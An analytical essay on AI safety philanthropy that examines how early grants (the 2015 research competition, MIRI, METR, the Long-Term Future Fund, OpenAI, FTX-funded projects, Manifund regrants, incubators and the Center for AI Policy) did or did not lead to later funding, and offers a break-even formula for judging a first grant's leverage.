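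Few of these were seed grants in the strict sense. The winners included the president of the main American society for AI research and one of its past presidents, whose careers were already established. The money gave them a small incentive to try a new subject. Many projects received about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. The institute had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win, and some strong applicants withdrew, possibly for that reason.

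At least six of the 37 later received larger grants from AI safety funders, or led organisations that did. The table leaves out some of their other grants, so the ratios are minimums.

| Recipient in 2015 | First grant | Later grants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | $342,727 | $17.5 million for his research centre, 2016 and 2021 | 51 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $250,000 | $3.75 million, 2017 | 15 |
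| Paul Christiano, UC Berkeley | $50,000 | $3.7 million for the Alignment Research Center, 2022 | 74 |
| AI Impacts | $49,310 | $546,000, 2022 | 11 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | $111,757 | $450,000 in 2022, and an earlier grant of unstated size | over 4 |
| SPARC, a summer programme | $88,050 | A grant of unstated size | unknown |

The later grants in the table total about $26 million, nearly four times what the institute gave the 37 projects combined. Two-thirds of the $26 million went to one person's research centre. A donor who had funded a handful of the 37 projects at random would probably not have picked that person's.

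The other 31 shouldn't be counted as failures. Some were unlikely to seek more AI safety money because they studied neighbouring subjects, such as autonomous weapons, the future of work or the risks of AI in financial markets. A professor who kept working on reliable software could have raised plenty from ordinary science funders, and none of it would appear in this table. Others may have described their work differently to get the grant without changing it much. In a review 18 months later, Open Philanthropy said it had become more worried about researchers who present what they would have done anyway as AI safety.

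### How much the 2015 grants caused

Russell's grant is the biggest success, but his later funding is also among the easiest to explain without it. He was already one of the best-known AI researchers. Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch his Center for Human-Compatible AI in August 2016, a year after the competition, and later renewed its support with $11,955,246. The foundation had made AI risk a priority by March 2015, before anyone won a grant in the competition, so it would surely have come across him. The competition may still have helped by showing its staff a detailed proposal at the right moment. If there was a 5% chance that the centre depended on this, the leverage is about 2.6.

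Christiano's ratio is higher but even less informative. His $50,000 grant paid for research on AI systems that act as a human operator would want without asking each time. By 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI and an adviser to Open Philanthropy. The grants to his own organisation came seven years after the first grant, and those two roles explain them much better than that grant does.

The funding for AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do, looks more like a real seed grant. Its founder wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) that $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the $49,310 from the competition would together pay one part-time researcher until September 2016. Without that money, the project would quite possibly have stopped. There is some reason to doubt this, because Open Philanthropy's review says that eight grants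 went to people in the effective altruism movement who would have been "somewhat likely" to do similar work anyway, though it doesn't name them.

The review is more favourable to some projects. Daniel Dewey, who had since joined Open Philanthropy, thought four were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others, about a quarter of the 37, looked good enough for the foundation to consider funding itself and seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. He had low confidence in these judgements, and he was assessing a programme that he had helped run and his employer had helped fund.

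Open Philanthropy's money paid for the lowest-ranked projects, about eight of the 37, which were below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. After a year, six of them were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. These few first-year reports are weak evidence, but they suggest that decent projects remained when the competition ran out of money.

By the time of the review, the competition's grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The competition may also have mattered for people who won nothing. Russell had argued for similar wording in a call for proposals from the National Science Foundation, years before the agency's joint programme with Open Philanthropy. An official there had contacted him partly because of an open letter from the institute, but Open Philanthropy wasn't sure whether the grants themselves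 had anything to do with it.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky started the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) under another name in 2000, long before the 2015 competition. Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the money, which is the closest thing to a seed grant that MIRI received. Private donors then supported it for years before any large foundation took an interest.

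In a 2015 grant competition, MIRI won $250,000 for mathematical work and simple models, including models of an AI system that doesn't resist its programmers' corrections. Two years later, as Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records, the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. By 2015 MIRI's former executive director was working at GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, and his successor shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, so the foundation didn't need the competition to learn about MIRI. Such close ties make it hard to know what anyone learned from any single grant.

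An investor would probably have given up on MIRI long before 2017. A donor in 2000 who counted only the first five or ten years of follow-on funding would have called it a failure. One who counted the 2017 grant would need to explain why the Atkinses deserve credit for it when so many other people had kept the institute running. MIRI has also shifted most of its effort to warning the public and governments about advanced AI, so a donor who gave for the mathematics should ask how much of the later money paid for mathematics.

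### From a team at the Alignment Research Center to METR

METR started as a team within Christiano's Alignment Research Center. It had no obvious seed grant, because its first staff could rely on money that donors had given to the centre as a whole.

Open Philanthropy granted the centre $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million that November, according to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists another $2,179,000 from Tallinn. The first large grants for the testing team itself came in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $3,247,000 for it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) lists $1,401,000, though the two figures may include some of the same money.

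By October 2024 the team was independent and had much more funding. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint effort by METR and the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities. About $17 million of that was for METR.

That $17 million is 64 times the centre's first $265,000, but less than 5 times the total of the three 2022 grants. Neither ratio is clearly right, because the centre mainly did research on how to align AI, and only part of the grant money can have gone to testing. A donor who supported the centre in March 2022 may have helped to start METR without intending to.

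The centre probably helped the team start sooner, because a new group inside an existing nonprofit can hire people before it has its own board, bank account or donors. If that saved METR six months, it also gave the team work to show by 2023, when AI companies and governments suddenly wanted tests. But that demand would have helped almost any competent testing group raise money, and Christiano's reputation might have been enough to attract donors to a separate organisation from the start.

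The Audacious Project supports work on many problems, and some of its donors might otherwise have given to health or the environment, so much of the $17 million may have been new money for AI safety. Several foundations that METR now lists as supporters, including the Packard Foundation and The Pew Charitable Trusts, also support many causes, so their money may have been new to AI safety too.

METR takes no money from AI companies, although it uses free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. METR therefore can't directly receive the new wealth that many small funders hope for, and it will keep needing donors with other sources of income.

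### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants were closer to seed grants than the 2015 awards were. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150, an average of about $42,000. After an unexpected donation of about $715,000, the fund had reopened applications for two weeks, so some recipients got their grants because of good timing.

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up what had become of the recipients from that round and the one before. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and judged the other 23 from what he could find online.

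| Outcome by 2021 | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear cases were successes, the total would be 17, or 74%. Those six received more than a third of the money. Sempere first assumed that people with no visible results had produced nothing, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

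Sempere's two published examples show what counted as success. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His earlier videos had an average audience of about 20,000, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, but Sempere couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000. Its founder said the money kept it open until 2020, when it began to support itself. Sempere thought the case for the centre was about as strong as it had been three years earlier, and judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

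Neither example gives much evidence about leverage. Sempere compared each project with what he thought the fund had expected of it, not with what would have happened without the grant, and he didn't add up later fundraising. He noticed that people with experience in the work they proposed did much better. This might mean that the fund should wait until people have shown what they can do, but then only those who can afford to work unpaid would get the chance to show it.

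The fund later supported the training programme MATS and David Krueger, who was setting up an AI safety group at Cambridge. Krueger already had a university post, so his group would probably have existed without the grant, which probably helped it start sooner or grow larger. The support for MATS is more likely to have had large leverage, because the programme was young and needed money for each new group of trainees.

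A complete count would be difficult for anyone outside the fund. Bergal and colleagues report 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, and 52 of the recipients asked the fund not to publish anything about them. People working on sensitive subjects may have good reasons for this. If people whose plans seem shaky also prefer privacy, the public list will look better than the fund's real record.

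The fund's own money can also be counted twice. According to Bergal's *Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund received $1,417,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund at the end of 2021. If Tallinn later gave money to one of the fund's grantees, he had probably paid for part of the first grant too.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has attracted far more money than any other organisation that AI safety donors supported early on. Its case is hard to judge because most of that money has paid for more capable AI, which many of the same donors regard as the danger.

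Unlike projects that began with small grants, OpenAI opened as a nonprofit in 2015 with announced pledges of up to $1 billion from backers including Musk. Open Philanthropy then gave it $30 million over three years, by far the foundation's largest AI grant at the time (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In return, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work.

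Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the work the money would fund. It thought that a few companies and laboratories at the front of AI research would shape safety research and government action, and that OpenAI was likely to be one of them, especially if powerful AI arrived within 20 years. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research and serious thought about policy. The foundation admitted that it couldn't communicate all its reasons.

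The grant to OpenAI was a very good forecast of which organisation would matter. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft, which alone is 33 times the grant. But the follow-on ratio is useless here because it doesn't depend on what the later money pays for. If that money pays for work that makes the world more dangerous, a grant that caused more of it did more harm.

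People who defend the $30 million grant to OpenAI say that the later money didn't depend on it, which is the opposite of the usual argument for a seed grant. OpenAI had been operating for more than a year and could have asked its original backers for more. They argue that without the grant it would probably have run short of money sooner and turned to investors before 2019, so the grant may even have delayed its move towards business.

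Critics reply that OpenAI needed an impressive result before investors would pay billions, and that nobody could know which experiment would produce one. They compare the research to buying lottery tickets. Suppose each ticket costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of winning. With $100 million, OpenAI would have a 63% chance of at least one win, and a $30 million grant would raise that to 73%. If OpenAI could already spend $300 million, the same grant would add only about one percentage point. The harm done by the grant therefore depends on how firm the other pledges were.

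The defenders don't accept the lottery comparison. Investors often back a research company because of its people and some modest progress, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to wait for one big win. It seems to me more likely that the grant sped OpenAI up or slowed it down by some months than that it decided the company's fate. Even months could matter to someone who thinks the world needs more time to prepare for advanced AI. Karnofsky himself has said that faster progress is bad in that respect, other things being equal.

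The price of the board seat drew criticism within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) questioned why Open Philanthropy would pay so much for it. When a reader suggested that the foundation just wanted to spend $30 million on AI and nobody else could use that much, Hoffman pointed out that this contradicted its stated reason. Defenders answered that young organisations often offer board seats to large backers, and that OpenAI had been happy to have Karnofsky and hadn't bargained hard.

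Others objected to the personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Critics wanted outsiders to review decisions made among people this close. Readers can use the disclosure to discount the foundation's reasoning, but they can't tell from it what a less connected funder would have done.

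The grant should be judged by what Karnofsky achieved on OpenAI's board, since that was the reason for making it. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did. The grant's defenders say that he kept safety and governance on the agenda and got other leaders to spend time on them. They add that one board member's influence is hard to prove and that legal limits may prevent them from saying more. That is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with almost no evidence of benefit to weigh against the possible harm.

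### The FTX collapse

In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX became a major funder of AI safety through its foundation's Future Fund, which made large grants quickly. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that many promised grants would probably never be paid.

Grantees who had not yet been paid lost money they had planned around. Those who had been paid had to decide whether the money really belonged to FTX's customers, and might have to repay it even if they had spent it on salaries.

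The Alignment Research Center (ARC) got through FTX's collapse easily because it had spent little of its FTX grant and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) says that it had received $1.25 million and would set the money aside for FTX's customers and creditors. By 2024 ARC had returned it, less legal and administrative costs. Open Philanthropy granted ARC exactly $1.25 million in the month of the collapse, but neither organization describes this grant as a replacement, and the equal amounts may be a coincidence.

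Stanford University could also absorb the loss of its FTX gifts because of its size. Fortune (2023) reports that the gifts totaled about $5.5 million, according to a lawsuit, and that Stanford would return them. Most of the money was for research on preventing pandemics.

One would expect recipients like these to survive. In its statement, the centre acknowledges that the choice was harder for groups that had poorer prospects of raising more money and had already spent their grants, particularly on projects they would never have started without FTX. Such a group might have closed and had little reason to publish an account of it. The two good outcomes are therefore weak evidence of how most grantees fared.

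FTX's collapse is one of the best chances to learn what AI safety grants cause, because it took money away from projects for a reason unrelated to their quality. The FTX grant to the Alignment Research Center seems to have had almost no leverage, because others were ready to pay. Someone with the full list of promised grants could check how many of the other projects found money elsewhere, how long it took and how much smaller they became. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since the collapse left less money for everyone and many grantees were looking for it at once.

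A group that depends on one donor can quickly run out of money if that donor leaves. Suppose a group spends $50,000 a month and has $150,000 in the bank. If it loses a donor who covers 80% of its budget, its savings will last less than four months. If the donor covered half, they will last six. A full round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to pay, so the group would need emergency money in the first case and might just manage in the second if it cut some costs.

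Some early funders had considered the risk of a group relying on too few donors. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $50,000 to Ought, an AI research nonprofit, partly because almost all of Ought's money came from two sources. A grant that small can't replace a lost donor, but it may give the group another funder who already knows its work and can decide quickly in an emergency.

Having several funders helps less if their money comes from the same person. A group with grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 could have thought it had three independent funders, although much of the money came from Tallinn. The field as a whole now depends similarly on Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 70% of the 2025 funding estimated in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Its wealth is more secure than FTX's was, but it could still change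 its priorities, and few of its larger grantees could find another donor of that size.

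## What followed the grants made since 2023

The FTX collapse led indirectly to the best-documented recent group of small grants. FTX's Future Fund had used regrantors, and an anonymous donor who liked the arrangement wanted it to continue. Manifund agreed to run it. In 2023 the donor funded budgets of up to about $400,000 each for five regrantors. Manifund gave eleven others budgets of about $50,000 each, mostly from a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant.

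### Counting the 2023 grants

Manifund sent $2.06 million to 88 projects that year. Of these, 34 raised a total of $45,000 by selling impact certificates, which are shares that pay out if a funder later awards the project a prize. The other 54 received ordinary grants. Manifund lists 27 projects under technical AI safety ($1.57 million) and ten under AI governance ($112,000). A project can appear in both categories, so together they contain between 27 and 37 projects, which received at most $1.68 million.

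Four projects received about two-thirds of the technical money. The largest grant, $400,000, paid for computing and other costs of research that Ethan Perez was supervising. Apollo Research received $335,000, the training programme MATS $190,000 and Timaeus $143,000. Of the four, only Timaeus was a new organisation without other funders. Grants to the other 23 projects averaged about $22,000, so most of the year's seed grants must be among them.

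At least six recipients later raised more money: Timaeus, Apollo, Robert Long (through Eleos AI), the newsletter ChinaTalk, the software project Neuronpedia, and MATS, which was running its tenth programme by 2026. That is between 16% and 22% of the group, and the true share is probably higher, because small projects rarely announce what they raise.

The number of projects that stopped is harder to establish. Neither Manifund's review of 2023 nor its appeal for 2026 lists projects that closed. Many of the small grants also paid for a single piece of work. One recipient got $10,500 to write an introduction to singular learning theory, and another got $3,000 to explain the role of a Chinese cybersecurity agency. If they finished and never asked for money again, their projects didn't fail, even though they received no follow-on funding.

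The next table uses the later sums that have a published figure or estimate. It counts $36.2 million for Timaeus (including 20% of the full Resolution grant), about $20 million for Apollo and $2 million for Eleos.

| Later money counted | Total | Per dollar of 2023 AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $58.2 million | 35 |
| Without Apollo | $38.2 million | 23 |
| Without Timaeus | $22.0 million | 13 |
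| Without either | $2.0 million | 1.2 |

Timaeus and Apollo account for 97% of the total, and both figures are uncertain. Manifund chose how much of Resolution's money to credit to Timaeus and estimated the size of Apollo's investment round. The figure in the bottom row is too low because it leaves out ChinaTalk, Neuronpedia and MATS. If ChinaTalk and Neuronpedia had raised $2 million each, the figure would be 3.6.

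The ratio of 35 is much lower after excluding funding that would have come anyway. In the middle case for Timaeus, the regrantors caused about $2.6 million of later funding. If their grants also raised the chances of Apollo's investment round and Eleos's funding by five percentage points each, that adds $1.1 million. The total of $3.7 million gives the year's AI safety grants a leverage of about 2. Both five-point figures are guesses, but even if the regrants had caused all of Apollo's and Eleos's later funding, the leverage would be only about 15.

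Manifund's records would allow a better estimate, because applicants post their proposals publicly. By its count, regrantors initiated 16 of the year's 54 grants, so at most 38 came through its open call, which drew 150 proposals. Someone could look up what happened to the 110 or more proposals that weren't funded. The regrantors didn't rank the proposals, so it isn't possible to compare those just above and below a cutoff, and some of the unfunded ones were clearly weak. Even a rough comparison between the funded projects and the better unfunded proposals would show how often people with a plausible plan found money elsewhere.

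### What other donors added on the same site

Anyone who sees a regrant on Manifund's site can add money to it, so we can check whether regrants attract other donors there. In 2023 about 40 people unconnected to the programme gave $95,000 to projects, or about 5 cents for each dollar from regrantors. One man's $25,000 gift to Joseph Bloom was more than a quarter of that total. Manifund had also hoped that good regrants would encourage people to donate to the regrantors' budgets, but few did.

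The 2025 cycle looks much the same. Manifund lists the eight projects that received the most from regrantors, $1.11 million in all. Other donors on the site gave them about $124,000, or 11 cents per regranted dollar. Of that, $103,000 went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the long-established forum LessWrong and was already well known. The other seven projects received 2 cents from other donors per regranted dollar.

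These figures may leave out money that donors give directly after hearing about a project through Manifund. Coefficient Giving's $5,000 for Gavin Leech's survey followed a forum post by Manifund, and someone contacted MATS about funding after seeing its proposal on the site. Still, if ordinary donors took regrants as strong certification, some of the effect should be visible on the page where they can see who has given.

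### How Manifund chose its successes

For its 2026 appeal, Manifund asked Claude Cowork, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, to rank its past regrants by how well they had turned out. Manifund listed the assistant's first five choices and its eighth as "top hits", without explaining why it skipped the sixth and seventh. One entry covers two grants, so the list includes seven of the 201 projects the regrantors have backed. Those seven received about $741,000, roughly 15% of the money.

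An AI ranking is no worse than asking staff to name their favourites, and readers can check this one because Manifund published it. But an AI assistant that works from public information will tend to find projects that became organisations, and could easily miss a $20,000 study that changed how an AI company trains its models. The list omits the largest grant of 2023, which funded the research that Perez supervised and produced no new organisation. Aschenbrenner, the regrantor, sensibly paid half at first and the rest two months later, after seeing progress.

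The list includes Timaeus, Long, Bloom and the WMDP benchmark. Its other three projects differ a lot in how much they support the case for seed grants.

**Neuronpedia** received its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023. At the time it was a game about what the parts of a neural network do. Its developer later turned it into free software for studying the insides of AI models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use the software. The Long-Term Future Fund, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have since supported it.

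Manifund doesn't say how much these funders gave, so nobody can work out a ratio from its account. One of the four may not count, because the regrantors who backed Neuronpedia got most of their budgets from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so part of the later money came from the same donor as the first. The later funders were also paying for something quite different from the game. A $2,500 grant covers at most a few weeks of a programmer's time, and its main effect may have been to persuade the developer that someone in the field cared about the work.

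Widespread use doesn't guarantee funding either. TransformerLens, a software library that Bloom maintained when he received his regrant, was already a leading tool for this kind of research in 2023. But in the summer of 2025 the project was raising bridge funding, and three regrantors gave it about $18,000.

**ChinaTalk** received about $38,000 between September 2023 and August 2024, slightly more than its annual budget. The money let its founder, Jordan Schneider, do less of the paid consulting that had supported him. According to Richardson, the newsletter grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000 after the first regrant and wrote about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media noticed it. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and funding from Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving.

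ChinaTalk is a stronger case than Neuronpedia because we know what the money changed. It let Schneider, who edited the newsletter part-time, spend more hours on it, and no other outside funder was offering to pay for them. But ChinaTalk already had a substantial audience, and its subject became far more prominent when DeepSeek alarmed American investors in January 2025. Funders who had avoided China might have sought out Schneider then, even if he had spent the previous year consulting. The regrants may have mattered most because they paid for the DeepSeek coverage that made him an obvious person to fund.

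**Apollo Research** is the weakest example of a seed grant, as Manifund largely acknowledges. It already had eight people and about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund when it launched in May 2023. Three regrantors added $335,000 between August and December. It has since grown to around 40 people and tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Manifund says Apollo's investment round implies a return of about 10x on the regrants. It seems to get this figure by dividing the $20 million by the $2 million of early money. Adding the regrants to the early money lowers the result to 8.6x. As with Timaeus, this calculation assumes that the early donors caused everything that followed.

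The leverage could still be respectable. The regrants would have a leverage of 1 if they raised the chance of the investment round by just 1.7 percentage points, and about 3 if they raised it by five points. The smaller rise is easy to believe, because the regrants made up about a seventh of Apollo's early money. Without the round, much of the investors' money would probably have gone to companies outside AI safety. But investors expect Apollo to sell something, and its products may not be what the 2023 donors most wanted.

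Some of the credit for Apollo may belong to MATS, where Marius Hobbhahn, one of Apollo's founders, had done research. His work there was part of the reason Tristan Hume, one of the regrantors who funded Apollo, also gave $150,000 to MATS. Hobbhahn is now a Manifund regrantor himself.

### The grants that Manifund liked less

Richardson also reviewed three regrants that he thought were poor uses of the programme: $200,000 to Epoch AI for a new benchmark, $250,000 to a publishing platform at the Center for AI Safety, and $100,000 to SaferAI.

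He objected to the Epoch grant not only because Epoch had other funders, but also because the proposal was confidential, so other donors could learn almost nothing from it. He also worried that the benchmark might speed up AI development, because companies can train their models on problems whose answers are easy to check. OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its problems. He accepted that people disagree about whether such work does harm.

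He worried that SaferAI's inexperienced leaders were expanding it too quickly. He thought more money would not solve that problem and might make it worse, though he didn't object to using the grant to pay the director a salary. Adam Gleave, who made the grant, shared some of the concern but stood by his decision. He said SaferAI was one of very few policy groups in the EU to have made any progress, and the only one he could think of in France.

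Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, pointed out that all three were grants of $100,000 or more from one very busy regrantor to established groups that already had money. The first year's figures had shown a similar problem. Most of the regrantors with large budgets made few grants, and in the last weeks of December three of them committed much of what they had left. They offered more than Manifund had available, so it had to turn down two projects it would normally have approved.

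Chen said that the three grants weren't bad, but that other funders could have made them just as well, so they shouldn't be compared with the top hits as examples of failure. Coefficient Giving has recently committed $68 million to Epoch, which is 340 times the regrant that Richardson criticised and a higher ratio than Long's. Ranking Manifund's grants by follow-on ratio alone would therefore put one of its least favourite near the top, even though there is little reason to think the regrant led to that commitment, since Coefficient Giving was already funding Epoch.

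### Organisations from incubators

Manifund has thought about supporting its grantees in batches, as the start-up programme Y Combinator and the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship do. Catalyze Impact does this for AI safety founders, giving them training and mentors and introducing them to a network of donors who make first grants. In principle, an incubator can claim more credit for what follows than a funder who receives a finished proposal, because some of its founders would never have started without it.

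Eleven organisations took part in Catalyze's London programme in the winter of 2024–25. At the end, Catalyze published each one's plans and fundraising target. The table lists nine of the eleven.

| Organisation | What it planned to do | Money sought |
|---|---|---|
| TamperSec | Build a secure box that detects tampering with AI chips | Up to $2 million |
| More Light | Protect whistleblowers at AI companies | About $700,000 |
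| Luthien | Turn research on controlling untrusted AI models into usable software | $500,000 |
| Aintelope | Test whether safe behaviour in animals can be copied in AI | $475,000 |
| Wiser Human | Test safeguards against AI models that try to evade them | $400,000 |
| An unnamed company | Automate AI safety research | $400,000 |
| Live Theory | Develop research methods that adapt to their context | $100,000 to $500,000 |
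| Anchor Research | Test AI systems that run for days or weeks | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Lyra Research | Use existing AI models to do safety research | $100,000 |

The remaining two were Netholabs and the AI Leadership Collective. Netholabs records the brain activity of mice to model whole brains, and was looking for investors. The AI Leadership Collective runs fellowships for employees of AI companies.

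Some of these projects had started before the programme. Jonathan Happel had worked full-time on TamperSec since September 2024, with support from sources including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another start-up programme. Anchor Research grew out of research its founder was already doing. Catalyze can claim at most to have helped such projects grow faster. It would have the strongest claim to credit where a founder arrived without a project or met a co-founder in the programme.

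One or two organisations will probably also dominate whatever total Catalyze eventually reports. The nine groups were seeking between $4.7 million and $5.3 million together, about 40% of it for TamperSec. TamperSec, Netholabs and the unnamed company had all chosen to be for-profit. If one of them raises $20 million from investors, it will outweigh every grant to the others, much as Apollo outweighs most of Manifund's list.

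Luthien has the clearest funding record so far. By the end of the programme it had a seed grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and in April 2025 Ryan Kidd gave it $20,000 through Manifund, about 4% of its target. None of the other ten appears by name in the 146 regrants that Manifund lists from then until June 2026. That is only weak evidence that they struggled, because they may have raised money elsewhere or changed their names. A fair account of the programme would show how much each of the eleven raised each year, who funded it, and what its founders did next if it closed.

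Halcyon Futures makes a much larger claim, that some 20 organisations it has backed have raised over $300 million. That averages about $15 million each, but a few companies could account for most of the total. If three had raised $80 million each, the other 17 would have raised only about $3.5 million each. Halcyon backs companies as well as nonprofits, so some of the money is probably venture capital. A security company with good founders might have raised that from the same investors without Halcyon's help.

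To turn the claim into a follow-on ratio, a donor would need to know how much Halcyon itself put in, and would want separate totals for donations and investment. Leverage would be even harder to estimate, because Halcyon also helps its founders find staff. If that help led to the later funding, the founders might have raised as much without the grant.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which tried to persuade the US Congress to pass strict laws on advanced AI, named Lightspeed Grants and private donors as its first funders. Its best-known later backer was the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Lightspeed Grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both drew mainly on Jaan Tallinn's money, so the later support came largely from an existing funder rather than a new one.

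In 2025 the Center for AI Policy's director, Green-Lowe, announced that it had failed to raise money from the field's usual donors and would have to close unless it found some within 30 days. He warned that closing would damage the centre's relationships in Congress and make things harder for later advocates. The centre didn't raise the money. In its last normal week, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the staff finished an estimate of what their proposed law would cost and a report on AI agents, which they presented at a panel in a House office building.

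In two years the staff had held eight briefings and more than 400 meetings with congressional offices. Congress did not pass the bill they drafted, which would have required developers of the most advanced AI to obtain a licence, but offices accepted their suggested changes to three other bills. People at the centre said they didn't really know how much difference the work had made, since most of its value was supposed to come later, when a crisis or a change of mood made Congress ready to act. Ashton Carter's 1991 briefing was useful because it came at such a moment, but Carnegie had by then supported his circle for eight years.

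Among the larger funders that declined, Open Philanthropy told the centre that it respected the centre's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and lobbying record. Longview Philanthropy said that its donors couldn't afford to fund all the better options they had. A former employee thought that the centre's own mistakes had mattered more than he first believed. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two of the founding team also left early after disagreements about direction.

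The centre's legal form made fundraising harder. It was a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can lobby without the limits that apply to ordinary charities. Gifts to such a group aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to one. By one rough estimate, less than 3% of AI safety money goes to direct political advocacy. Even if the centre had performed very well, it would have been less likely than a research group to get large follow-on funding, and its first funders could have known that when they made their grants.

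After the centre closed, its director published a broader criticism of how AI safety funders make decisions. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored each application against written criteria and published the results. He argued that AI safety funders have no equivalent, that their staff have almost no experience at conventional foundations, and that they can't easily learn from their mistakes because nobody can tell which grants have reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The funders' rejection letters contained no scores or targets. He wrote that he might have refused the job or run the centre differently if he had known in 2023 what they expected for about $2 million.

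He would let funders overrule a points system's score as long as they wrote down why. His main concern was that people who judge by instinct would favour what they know, and he counted about four academic researchers for every advocate on the main funders' staffs.

One grantmaker replied that advocates would chase whatever the funders measured, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with junior staff. The director answered that funders could score the quality of the meetings too. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that the fund deliberately brought together people with different principles, and doubted that any working fund had formal criteria. Conventional foundations do publish such criteria, so his doubt was mistaken. Open Philanthropy also publishes a list of what it looks for, although it weighs the items as a whole. Other sceptics of advocacy worry less about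 procedure and more that a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or leave the country with a bad law that is hard to repeal.

The criticism comes from someone whose applications failed, and it relies heavily on short emails. A funder can write a vague rejection after a careful investigation, perhaps to spare the applicant's feelings. It is also unclear whether a scoring sheet would have saved the centre, since a funder that doubted its political skills could have given it a low score for them. His argument about learning is stronger, because a funder that doesn't record what it expected from a grant can't find out later whether its judgement was any good.

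Evaluators at the Long-Term Future Fund scored each application from −5 to +5, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold, which rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. A regression discontinuity needs a fixed threshold like this. Judging by its approval rate, the fund must have considered nearly 900 applications between January 2022 and April 2023. Only some of them will have scored near the threshold, and the fund's managers sometimes disagreed widely, but these scores may be the best existing records for testing the effects of seed grants in AI safety. The fund is now closing, so someone would have to preserve them.

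Apart Research, which trains AI safety researchers, came close to the same end in 2025, when it warned that its funding would run out in June. It made a milder version of the same complaint, that Open Philanthropy had engaged little with its work and had given it few chances to answer doubts. Four Manifund regrantors gave it $115,000, most of it from Richard Ngo, and other donors on the site added about $20,000. Apart survived. The emergency money may have saved it, or larger donors may have stepped in privately. Founders Pledge directed another $200,000 to it the following year. Unlike the Center for AI Policy, Apart could show donors a long list of finished research projects, and it wasn't asking them to pay for lobbying.

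## Deciding on a first grant and setting its terms

A donor deciding on a first grant should start by asking whether the work it pays for is worth the cost. If it is, the grant makes sense even if no one funds the project later. If it isn't, the grant makes sense only if the later funding it helps bring in adds enough value to make up the difference. The donor should then identify who might provide that funding, find out what would persuade them, and estimate how much the grant raises the chance that they will.

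A forecast of later funding is easier to check if it names the funder, the amount, the date and the result that the funding depends on. "Coefficient Giving might give $5 million in 2028 if this method picks out deceptive models in a blind test" does this, whereas "Larger funders will step in" fits almost any outcome. The donor can also ask a grantmaker there whether such a result would matter. If the grantmaker says the foundation would pay for the test itself, or doesn't fund this kind of work at all, the first grant would probably have little influence on that funder's giving.

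### How much likelier the later money has to become

Leverage adds as much value as the grant itself when the grant raises the chance of later funding by

break-even rise = S / (F × (1 − a))

where, as before, S is the first grant, F is the later funding, and a is the fraction of its good that the later money would do elsewhere. The rule assumes that a dollar of the first grant does as much direct good as a dollar of the later funding.

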